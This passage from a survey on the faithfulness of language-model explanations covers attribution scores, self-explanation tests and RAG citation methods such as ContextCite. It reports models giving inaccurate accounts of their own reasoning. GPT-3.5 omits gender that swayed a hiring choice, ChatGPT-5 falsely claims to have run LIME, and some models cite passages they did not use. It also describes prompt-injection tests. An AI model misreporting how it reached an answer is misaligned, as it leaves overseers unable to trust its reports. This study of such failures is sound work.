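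Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to notice. Another reason may be that features tied to the deleted word are no longer active, which leaves little for the scores to highlight. Missing information often causes bad answers. If someone had left the trains sentence out of the bridge document, the omission might well explain the answer "1928", but no score on the remaining words could reveal it.

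### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even a correct attribution may be one of several that fit the evidence. Suppose the bridge document gives the year 1928 twice, and the model answers "1928" if either mention is present. The model might copy the first mention and use the second only when the first is missing, or it might do the reverse. Both explanations predict the same answer for every possible deletion, so no deletion test can distinguish them. Changing one mention to 1926 might, because the two explanations would then predict different answers.

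The problem grows when the question is about the data rather than one model. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, trained five kinds of model on them and computed SHAP values for each. All five models had low error, but their explanations differed mildly. Every model ranked the number of credit inquiries above the length of the credit history, matching the formula, but two of the five swapped the other two factors, whose true importance was nearly equal (25 and 24).

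Differences can be larger in real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, one training run will produce a model that relies more on income and another will produce one that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both models must therefore be wrong about one of them or call the features equal. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of only 0.52 between attributions for heart-trace classifiers that differed only in their random seed.

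These results don't make an attribution wrong about the model it came from, because two models that learned different things should have different explanations. Retraining is irrelevant to someone asking why a particular language model wrote "1928". The results matter if that person uses the attribution to draw conclusions about the next version of the model, or about the world.

A faithful explanation of a single model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the world. Suppose a sensor reading $x_1$ is the true signal plus some noise, and $x_2$ measures the noise alone. A model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, so $x_2$ rightly gets a high score, even though it is statistically unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and LRP among the methods that give importance to such inputs, called suppressor variables,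 and treats this as a defect. It is a defect if the scores are meant to show which inputs are related to the outcome, but if they are meant to show which inputs the model used, $x_2$ should get a nonzero score.

Caraker and colleagues, like Li, respond to the lack of a unique explanation by using many. Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between features they can't separate. Retraining a large language model that many times isn't feasible. Li keeps a set of about equally accurate explanations, called a Rashomon set after the film. One language model writes the explanations in words, and a second uses them to make predictions. These predictions were more accurate than those of competing methods on customer, medical and video-streaming data. But Li uses "faithful" to mean true to the patterns in the data, so better predictions are evidence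 of faithfulness in that sense and provide little information about what any one model computed.

Explanations can also be manipulated, so that an attribution changes drastically while the model's prediction stays almost the same.

### From a score to a test

Despite these objections, an attribution can still support a hypothesis, which we can test by changing the input. For example, if several methods give the building sentence the highest score, the model may have copied its date from there. If so, changing "1928" to "1926" in that sentence should change the answer to "1926".

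If the answer changes to "1926", the date came from that sentence, regardless of how reliable the attribution method is. If it stays "1928", the model probably had the date from training or from somewhere else in the prompt. If it becomes "1931", the sentence mattered, but perhaps not in the way the user supposed. A comparable edit elsewhere, such as changing "Workers" to "Engineers", can help check that the model isn't just sensitive to any change.

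The edit tests only the hypothesis it was designed for. It can show that the date came from the building sentence, but not why the model used that sentence rather than the one about trains. The user would need another edit to find that out, perhaps replacing "began building" with "began surveying the site for" and checking whether the model then answers "1931".

Editing a prompt can test whether the answer depends on particular tokens, but there are too many possible edits to try them all. A 1,000-token prompt contains 499,500 pairs of tokens, and an answer may depend on any of them. Attribution scores can help choose which edits to try first. If none of the high-scoring candidates changes the answer, though, the answer may still depend on other parts of the prompt.

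## Are a model's own explanations of its answers faithful?

A person who sees a high attribution score on "1928" still has to interpret it. Asking the model to explain its answer of 1928 is easier, and it works with any conversational model.

A model's explanation of its answer may well give the true reason. The same weights process the same document, and the attention heads can access vectors the model computed while answering. But the model often doesn't need those vectors to produce a reason that a person might sensibly give.

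Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, reasoning written before an answer can change the answer, because the model takes the reasoning as input when it generates the answer.

A self-explanation can be unfaithful in two ways. It is unsound if it names something that had no effect on the answer, and incomplete if it leaves out something that did (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*).

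*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures faithfulness by comparing the factors an explanation cites with those that influenced the answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the 26-year-old in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, in 30 per cent. Gender therefore influenced the answers, but the explanations never cited it. They cited personal traits and skills in about 84 per cent of trials and age in about two thirds.

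### Four ways to test a stated reason

The removal test deletes the words the model named and runs the question again. If the answer stays the same, the words may not have mattered. The test applies the idea behind comprehensiveness to words chosen by the model, and it has the same problems with repeated information and text broken by the deletion.

A tester can also ask the model for a counterfactual, which is an edit to the input that would change its answer. The tester then gives the model the edited input in a new conversation. The counterfactual is valid if the answer changes as predicted. The edit should also be small, since replacing the whole document would usually change the answer without explaining anything.

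In the hint test, the tester adds a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user favours option B. The tester then finds the questions where the cue changed the model's answer to B, and counts how many of the explanations mention the cue. This can catch incomplete explanations, but only those that omit the added cue.

Counterfactual simulatability asks whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model rates a patient's risk of heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and the explanation, and predicts how the first model will rate a somewhat different patient. Another run of the predictor sees the answer alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) introduced a measure of the difference, the normalised simulatability gain:

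$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, the gain is $0.10/0.40 = 0.25$, so the explanations removed a quarter of its errors. A negative gain means they made the predictor less accurate.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that the user adds "I think it was 1928" to the bridge question, and the model behaves as follows:

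| Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Document and question | 1931 |
| Document, question and the user's remark | 1928 |
| The same, with "1928" deleted from the document | 1931 |

When asked why it answered "1928", the model replies, "The document gives that year." This explanation passes the removal test because deleting the year from the document changes the answer. It fails the hint test because the model didn't mention the remark, which also changed the answer. The explanation is therefore sound but incomplete, and it would mislead anyone using it to predict the model's answers, since they would expect "1928" even without the remark.

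### Hints, edits and predictions

Luo and colleagues added hints to 2,000 multiple-choice questions and prompted two fairly small open models to give an answer with an explanation. They counted reasoning written before the answer as a kind of explanation. When the hint had changed the answer, the explanation mentioned the hint only 22.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 12 per cent for Gemma-4-12B. These figures are scaled up to allow for answers that changed by chance.

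A model's failure to mention a hint that affected its answer is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, at least for reasoning written before the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that with larger reasoning budgets, models mentioned the hint up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that a hint test had flagged as unfaithful passed other tests. A hint can also affect an answer by changing the reasoning, even if the model never mentions the hint. An explanation requested afterwards can't carry the hint's effect in this way, because the model has already given its answer.

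The tests can even move in opposite directions. When Luo and colleagues told the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed, the rate of mention fell to 2 per cent for Qwen and zero for Gemma. Yet a measure based on Matton and colleagues' work improved for both models. It takes each concept $c$ in a question, such as the hint, and correlates its effect on the answer with how often the explanations credit it:

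$$r = \text{corr}\big(\text{effect of } c \text{ on the answer},\ \text{how often explanations credit } c\big)$$

For Qwen this correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.48. A likely reason is that the instruction weakened the hints, so leaving them out of an explanation mattered less, while the hint test counts only the cases where a hint still worked. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) also found substantial disagreement between faithfulness measures when using them to choose explanations to put in prompts.

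Models seem to be particularly bad at proposing edits that would change their answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between valid edits and small ones. Suppose a model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, but would approve it at £35,000. It might propose raising the income to £200,000, which would change the answer but is nearly useless as an explanation, or to £31,000, which wouldn't change it. To do better, the model would have to predict its own answer to the edited application. The models didn't do this unprompted, and telling them to do it brought no significant improvement.

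The results on prediction are better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that explanations reduced the predictor's errors by 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, and 7,000 related cases from datasets on health, business and ethics. On the same measure, Luo and colleagues found that explanations increased the predictor's errors by 8 per cent for Qwen and 19 per cent for Gemma. The two results are compatible because Luo and colleagues used smaller models and deliberately chose questions on which a hint had changed the answer, where explanations are most likely to be incomplete.

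### Self-explanations against post-hoc methods

These studies mostly test self-explanations on their own. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares them with explanations from outside the model. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For example, a record listing a "Nikon D850" with a "Full-frame CMOS" sensor does not match one listing a "Nikon D750" with a "CMOS" sensor.

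The study tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B on ten datasets, three of them synthetic. Each reply had to contain a decision on whether the records matched, an importance score for every field or word, and a proposed edit to reverse the answer. The researchers tried a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

They compared these self-explanations with three post-hoc methods. LEMON is related to LIME. CERTA copies values from other records into one record of the pair until the answer flips, and MINUN searches for a short series of edits that flips it. A fourth method, ELLMER, is a hybrid that collects the fields or words the model's self-explanations rank highest under the three prompts, keeps the most frequent ones, and runs a post-hoc method on them alone.

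Teofili and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the top-ranked 10 per cent of fields or words, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90, and recording the model's F1 score each time. As in the original deletion test, they then calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area indicates a more faithful explanation.

| | Self-explanations | Post-hoc and hybrid |
|---|---|---|
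| Faithfulness, scoring fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, scoring words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Share of proposed edits to fields that flipped the answer | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |

Every difference between self-explanations and the post-hoc methods was statistically significant. The worked examples usually helped, but didn't close the gap.

The comparison of edits is somewhat uneven. CERTA had a perfect score on every dataset, but it tries edits on the model until one works, whereas a model writing a self-explanation cannot test its edits. CERTA's advantage matters to someone who needs a working edit, but it is only weak evidence about how well the model can predict its own behaviour. The faithfulness figures are also better for comparing methods on one model than for comparing models. Llama's F1 score on one dataset was only 0.59 before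 any words were removed, against 0.96 for ChatGPT-5, so Llama's area would tend to be smaller whatever the quality of its explanations.

Other results don't depend on comparing self-explanations with post-hoc methods. Changing the prompt often changed which fields a model ranked highest. The rank correlation between prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The importance a model assigned to words also didn't match well with the changes it proposed. When the models worked with single words, the words they proposed to change accounted for, on average, at most a quarter of the importance they had assigned.

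Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had arrived at their importance scores and collected 20 replies from each. Claude's replies described a rule of thumb based on which fields differed and stated that it had not run a formal method. Llama's replies described different methods. ChatGPT-5's replies usually claimed that it had run LIME and gave the formulas, although several called the scores "illustrative placeholders". The claim to have run LIME is false, because LIME requires many runs of the model on altered inputs, which a model can't carry out while writing one reply. Self-explanations can rarely be shown to be false in this way, without an experiment.

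For someone checking answers, it matters whether explanations are less faithful when the answer is wrong. Claude's faithfulness was worse on wrong answers by about 0.47 with two of the three prompts, and by 0.09 with the third, which contained examples. The difference was close to zero for the other two models and for CERTA and ELLMER. The 0.47 figure should be treated with caution because the measure tracks a fall in accuracy, and accuracy can't fall on answers that were already wrong.

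ELLMER's results suggest that models' self-explanations often identify roughly which parts of a record matter, even when their exact scores are poor. ELLMER was about as faithful as the full post-hoc methods, for as little as a tenth of the cost. It could not have done so if the self-explanations had regularly left out the important parts. This evidence is weak for records with three fields, because ELLMER keeps about half of the fields. It is stronger for single words, where ELLMER starts with five, though it adds more if those five hold less than half of the total importance.

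### Does a higher score mean a better explanation?

Faithful Serum, a method presented at the ACL conference in 2026, tries to make self-explanations more reliable by using attributions to guide them. This ties the explanation to something measured, but if the attribution misses the building sentence, the explanation may miss it too. Checking the explanation against the same attribution would not reveal the mistake.

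Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, revise explanations by intervention instead. Their method takes an explanation $E$, has a language model write a statement with the opposite meaning, $\neg E$, and adds that statement to the question. The score is the change in the model's output:

$$S_E = f(X) - f(X \mid \neg E)$$

For example, a model answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. When the prompt instead states that similar poles pull each other closer, the model answers "yes", so the explanation scores well. If the answer doesn't change, the explainer gets its earlier attempts and their scores and writes a new explanation. The process stops when the answer flips or after a set number of attempts (20 in the original experiments).

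The first version of *FaithLM* (2024) reports that, on a set of medical exam questions, the share of answers that flipped was 0.96 for explanations selected over several attempts and 0.70 for explanations written in one attempt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained the answers of Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. These were therefore not strictly self-explanations, since one model proposed explanations for another's answers and the method kept those that scored well.

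This score can rise for two reasons even if the explanations are no better. First, the added statement in the magnet example practically contains the new answer. A model that goes along with its prompt will say "yes" regardless of why it said "no" before, even if it had merely repeated a familiar phrase. Second, the method makes many attempts. If each new explanation has a 10 per cent chance of flipping the answer for reasons unrelated to whether the explanation is true, the chance of at least one flip in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88$. The models' wording was also partly random, so some answers could have flipped even without a new explanation.

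Chuang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that their score is a sound measure of faithfulness, and they find that the revised explanations are closer to those written by people. But closeness to human explanations is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found that when models were asked for their reasons, the words they picked were closer to human choices than attributions were, but generally less faithful.

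It would be fairer to improve an explanation with one test and grade it with another. Luo and colleagues come close to this. They prompt a model for an answer and an explanation, delete everything in the prompt that the model didn't credit in its explanation, and prompt it again in a new conversation. This guarantees a perfect score on the hint test, because any hint the model didn't mention has been deleted. They therefore also report the correlation measure, which rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen, and the simulatability gain, which rose from −0.08 to 0.21. The correlation isn't fully independent either, since a deleted hint has no effect and gets no credit, so the two match perfectly. The simulatability gain is the most independent of the three, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.47.

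This method improves faithfulness by changing the answer to fit the explanation, which is useful if the hidden influence was gender or a user's opinion. It could do harm in the bridge case. If the model's explanation is that the date came from the building sentence, the method deletes both the user's remark and the trains sentence. The model would then probably answer "1928" again, with a more complete explanation but no way to find the right date.

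Training raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses existing faithfulness measures as rewards in reinforcement learning. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measure how strongly an explanation supports its answer. More than 62 per cent of the explanations they analysed failed this test, and training on preferences between explanations improved the results. However, a model could learn to argue better for its answers without describing more accurately how it reached them.

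### Rationalisation or partial evidence

On one view, self-explanations are rationalisations, in which the model works out what would justify its answer, much as an outsider would. This fits ChatGPT-5's claims to have run LIME, and it fits the findings that self-explanations resemble human reasons and fail to predict the effects of small edits. It also fits the nursing example, since few people would offer gender as a reason to hire a nurse.

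The opposing view is that self-explanations are incomplete but contain information about the model. The main evidence is that they improved prediction across 18 models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also reports that models' explanations contain information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as faithful. An explanation can improve predictions and still give the wrong cause. Suppose a model refuses loans on the basis of postcode, but its explanation gives low income as the reason. If people in the postcodes it rejects tend to have low incomes, the explanation will help predict the model's decisions, although income played no part in them. It is therefore useful to someone who wants to know how the model will treat similar applicants, but dangerous to rely on when checking whether the model discriminates by postcode.

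A model's stated reasons are more useful for checking a single answer than its omissions, because a user can test a stated reason by editing the words it refers to, just as with a high attribution score. When an explanation omits a reason, it doesn't show the user which words to edit. For example, someone reading GPT-3.5's explanations for its choice of nurse would have had to think of swapping the genders on their own.

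## Which sources did an answer actually rely on?

Many systems retrieve passages that look relevant to a question, put them in the prompt and tell the model to cite the passage each sentence is based on. This setup is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Wallat and colleagues treat these citations as a special class of self-explanation. Like other self-explanations, the citations can be unfaithful, because a model can cite a passage it never used.

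### Causing a statement and supporting it

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, separate two things that people want from a citation. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to make a statement. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support the statement. On the bridge question, the two can come apart in either direction:

| Answer | How the model got it | Source that caused it | Source that supports it |
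|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Read the trains sentence correctly | Trains sentence | Trains sentence |
| 1928 | Misread the building sentence | Building sentence | None |
| 1931 | Recalled the date from training | None | Trains sentence |

When the model has misread a passage, a search for supporting sources finds nothing, so the user learns that something is wrong but not what. Contributive attribution would point to the building sentence, and the user could see the mistake at once. When the model has recalled the date from training, a citation of the trains sentence is correct, but the model added it after recalling the date.

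How likely citations are to show which sources an answer relied on depends partly on how the system produces them. Wallat and colleagues describe systems that write an answer first and then search for documents to support it, so the citations can't reflect how the answer came about. Other systems show the model documents before it answers but add the citations in a separate search afterwards, which has the same defect. If the model writes the citations along with the answer, they may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

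### ContextCite

ContextCite estimates what caused an answer by removing parts of the context at random:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Toss a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it.
3. Give the model the remaining sentences and compute the probability $p$ of the original answer.
4. Convert $p$ to a logit scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times.
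6. Fit a linear model that predicts the result of step 4 from which sentences were present. Its weights are the attribution scores.

The software only measures how likely the original answer would have been, without having the language model write new ones. Step 4 is there because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to predict with a linear model.

With only two sentences, one can try every combination. Suppose the probability of "1928" changes like this:

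| Sentences present | Probability of "1928" | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Building only | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Trains only | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| Neither | 0.27 | −1.0 |

Adding the building sentence raises the value in the last column by 3.9 whether or not the trains sentence is there, and adding the trains sentence lowers it by 1.9. Their scores are therefore 3.9 and −1.9. The negative score shows that the trains sentence counted against the answer.

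Real contexts are longer. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't find 98 weights from 32 measurements, since many different sets of weights would fit equally well. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero:

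$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i}\big(y_i - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is the logit-scaled probability in ablation $i$, $v_i$ marks each sentence as present (1) or absent (0), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This works if the answer depends on only a few sentences. In the Antarctica example it depended mainly on two, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences, so a much longer context needs only a few more ablations.

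ContextCite is close to LIME, except that it gives every sample equal weight, however much text is missing. Attribution takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, but the same runs can be reused for every statement in that answer. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use earlier results to choose each ablation, which reduced the number of runs by up to 30 per cent.

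### Two measures of success

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures the effect of removing the $k$ highest-scoring sources:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full context}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{context without the top } k)$$

In the bridge example, removing the building sentence lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.05, a drop of 2.7.

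The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the attributions predict the effects of new random ablations. It is the rank correlation, across ablations, between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the actual probabilities. For the four rows of the table, the sums are 2.0, 3.9, −1.9 and 0. These put the rows in the same order as the probabilities, so the LDS is 1, the maximum.

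With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on both measures, across question answering and summarisation. However, each measure favours a particular kind of method. Leave-one-out gets the best possible top-1 drop by definition, and ContextCite fits its weights to predict the effects of random ablations, which is what the LDS tests. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite with AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, using Qwen3-8B and questions about Wikipedia articles. ContextCite had a slightly better LDS (0.96 against 0.94), but AttriBoT had a much larger top-1 drop (100 against 62).

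Both measures also depend on removing sentences without changing the meaning of those that remain, which isn't always possible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie, so the ablation changes one fact as well as removing another.

### Checking a statement against its sources

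If the sources that caused a statement don't support it, the statement is more likely to be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a check:

1. Llama-3-8B answers a question with a short phrase.
2. ContextCite, using 256 ablations, finds the top $k$ sentences.
3. Llama merges the question and answer into a single statement.
4. Llama sees only the top sources and replies yes or no to whether one can conclude that the statement is true. Its probability of "yes" is the score.

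On the bridge question, the model would receive the statement that workers began building in 1928, and should answer that this does not establish when trains first crossed.

The experiment used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. For HotpotQA, step 4 used the whole documents that contained the top sentences. On both datasets, the check distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with a substantially higher AUROC than the same check with the entire context. The paper gives the AUROC values only in a graph.

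This is good evidence that the check works better with less text, but weaker evidence that causal attribution is the reason. Contexts in Natural Questions average 103 sentences, and a model may judge any handful of sentences more reliably than a context that long. Llama's answers also improved when it answered the questions again from the top sources alone. To isolate the effect of causal attribution, the experiment would have needed a comparison with equally few sentences chosen another way, such as by their similarity to the answer. The model that wrote the answer also does the checking, so it could misread the building sentence a second time.

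### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite starts from scratch with every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do most of the work in advance with a method called AT2. It relies on the fact that some attention heads are much more informative than others. When a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the match report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. AT2 therefore gives each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$ its own coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, and scores source $s$ as:

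$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

$\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's attention to the source, averaged over the tokens of the statement. The researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the ablations' effects as well as possible.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. Including training, AT2 uses less computation than ContextCite with 32 runs per answer once there are more than about 2,000 answers to score. On both the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer with many ablations, and better than gradients or a plain average of the attention weights. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked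 nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

AT2 still has one weakness of attention weights. It would give each source the same score whether the candidate date was "1928" or "1931", whereas ContextCite would give the trains sentence a negative score for one date and a positive score for the other. AT2 also needs white-box access, and its coefficients apply only to the model it learned them from.

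### Do citations reflect the documents used?

Most people see only the citations a model writes. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite documents. They took a few words that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different document and asked the question again. Among answers that repeated the words, the model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time when it was chosen at random, 57 per cent when the model had classified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

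Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control in which they planted nothing. The control shows that the last of those figures is hard to interpret, because a model may well cite a document again if it has already cited it. In their own version of the test, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B cited 79 to 90 per cent of such documents after the planting, but it had cited all of them before.

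For documents the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero, since the prompt without the planted words is the original prompt. The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 2.9 per cent on a set about web pages. The control can't explain why these rates are so far below 57 per cent. The two studies used different models and citation formats, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, whether or not it repeated the planted words.

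In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but the test shows only that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It doesn't show that the original citation of the Ledger article was wrong. They also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may be following its instructions when it cites one containing the words of its answer. And the planted words may have helped cause the second answer, which one could test by measuring how much they raised its probability.

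Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None did detectably better than the original model, and one did 3 percentage points worse on the web questions. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

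van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same question with a relevant one-sentence document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, and measured the effect on whether the model would open a citation bracket or end the sentence. The decision to cite depended heavily on early layers that matched "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The model's representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive parts. van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

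If so, a citation could be correct without showing much about where the answer came from. But the irrelevant documents were about different subjects, so the comparison was bound to highlight name matching. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test.

Some systems summarise the retrieved documents before the model sees them. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a citation may then lead to the summary rather than to a passage in the original that a reader could check.

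### Sources that repeat or depend on each other

ContextCite's linear model assumes that each source has a separate effect. Suppose an answer has a logit-scaled probability of 4 when the model has the information it needs, and −4 when it doesn't. The information might be in two sources that each give the full answer, or split between two sources that the model has to combine:

| | Either source is enough | The model needs both |
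|---|---|---|
| Fall when one source is removed | 0 | 8 |
| Fall when both are removed | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 and 0 | 8 and 8 |
| ContextCite scores, ignoring the penalty | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

ContextCite gives the same scores in two opposite situations, and Shapley values would too. The LDS can't be used to detect the problem either, because it is a respectable-looking 0.82 in both. A user who sees two high scores can tell the situations apart by removing each source alone, then both together.

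With more copies, ContextCite's scores shrink. A copy makes a difference only when every other copy is missing, so with $n$ copies each gets $8/2^{n-1}$. Five copies get 0.5 each, and LASSO may reduce that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that duplicates may break the linear assumption, and suggest holding back a few ablations to check the fit.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with an example. A person asks the way to a café, two people say to turn left, a third says to turn right, and the person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues argue that the first adviser deserves the credit and the second, who only repeated the advice, should get almost none. But their method scores each source by the information it adds to everything else in the context. Neither of the first two advisers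 adds anything to what the other said, so both get zero, as the paper's proof for exact copies confirms.

*MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit for an answer among its sources. A language model rates how well each source supports each key point, and the method uses those ratings to split the credit among sources that cover the same point. This is a sensible way to pay publishers, for example, but it measures how well the sources support the answer, not whether they caused it. Applying Shapley values to the model's actual behaviour is practical only for small numbers of documents, according to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), and treating documents as independent to simplify the calculation is unrealistic when they all address the same question.

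A source can also influence a later part of an answer through an earlier part. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite may find no source for the age, because it keeps the first sentence fixed while it removes parts of the context. CAGE is meant for such cases and traces influence back through the generated text. In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, it found both relevant sentences in the prompt, while direct attribution missed one.

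### A source that is false

If the bridge document had misprinted the date of the first train as 1913, the model might copy the error. ContextCite would correctly identify the sentence about trains as the cause, that sentence would support the answer, and the answer would pass the check described above. Attribution can't show that the source is wrong, but it identifies which sentence the user can compare with another document.

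ContextCite works well when someone has tampered with the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to take over the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. As with the planted cues described earlier, the researchers knew what had changed the answer, but such a strong influence is easy to find. In a smaller set of handwritten attacks on another model, ContextCite ranked the injection first in 90 per cent of cases. One of its failures involved an instruction that changed only a detail of the answer.

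### An answer the model already knew

When Llama-3-8B correctly named the party of the Australian politician Robert Askin, the highest ContextCite score for any sentence in the article it was given was 0.04. On a news summary, the top score was 34. The model may have known Askin's party from training, or the article may have repeated the information so often that no single sentence mattered, and the scores can't distinguish between the two.

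To study this problem, Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew by training three of them further on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then asked questions with six passages in the prompt, three from those documents and three from documents the models had not seen. After the extra training, the scores from ContextCite and two other removal-based methods tended to fall. They also used the scores of four methods to guess which passages the model had already learned from. The best result was 52 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

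Trinh and colleagues call the changed scores unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model could supply the facts without it. That standard is closer to corroborative attribution. If removing a passage no longer changes the answer, a low score is correct in the sense that the answer didn't depend on the passage. But a model can take a date from a document even if it could have produced the same date without it, and in that case a low score misses the model's use of the document. Duplicate passages cause the same problem, but here one of the copies is in the model's weights, where the user can't remove it.

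The user can make the two copies disagree by editing the date in the document, as described earlier. Wallat and colleagues propose a similar test. One of their conditions for a faithful citation is that altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the answer or the way the model reaches it. But a changed answer shows only that the model follows the document when it conflicts with information stored in the model.

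## Can internal attribution patterns detect unsupported statements?

Editing a source and asking the question again checks one answer at a time, whereas a detector that uses a model's internal activity could check every answer automatically. Many such detectors are based on the idea that if a statement draws little on the supplied text, the model may have invented it.

The idea fails in two cases, so how well it works depends on how common they are. If the model misreads the building sentence, the document strongly influences an answer it doesn't support. If the model recalls 1931 from training, the document supports an answer it barely influenced.

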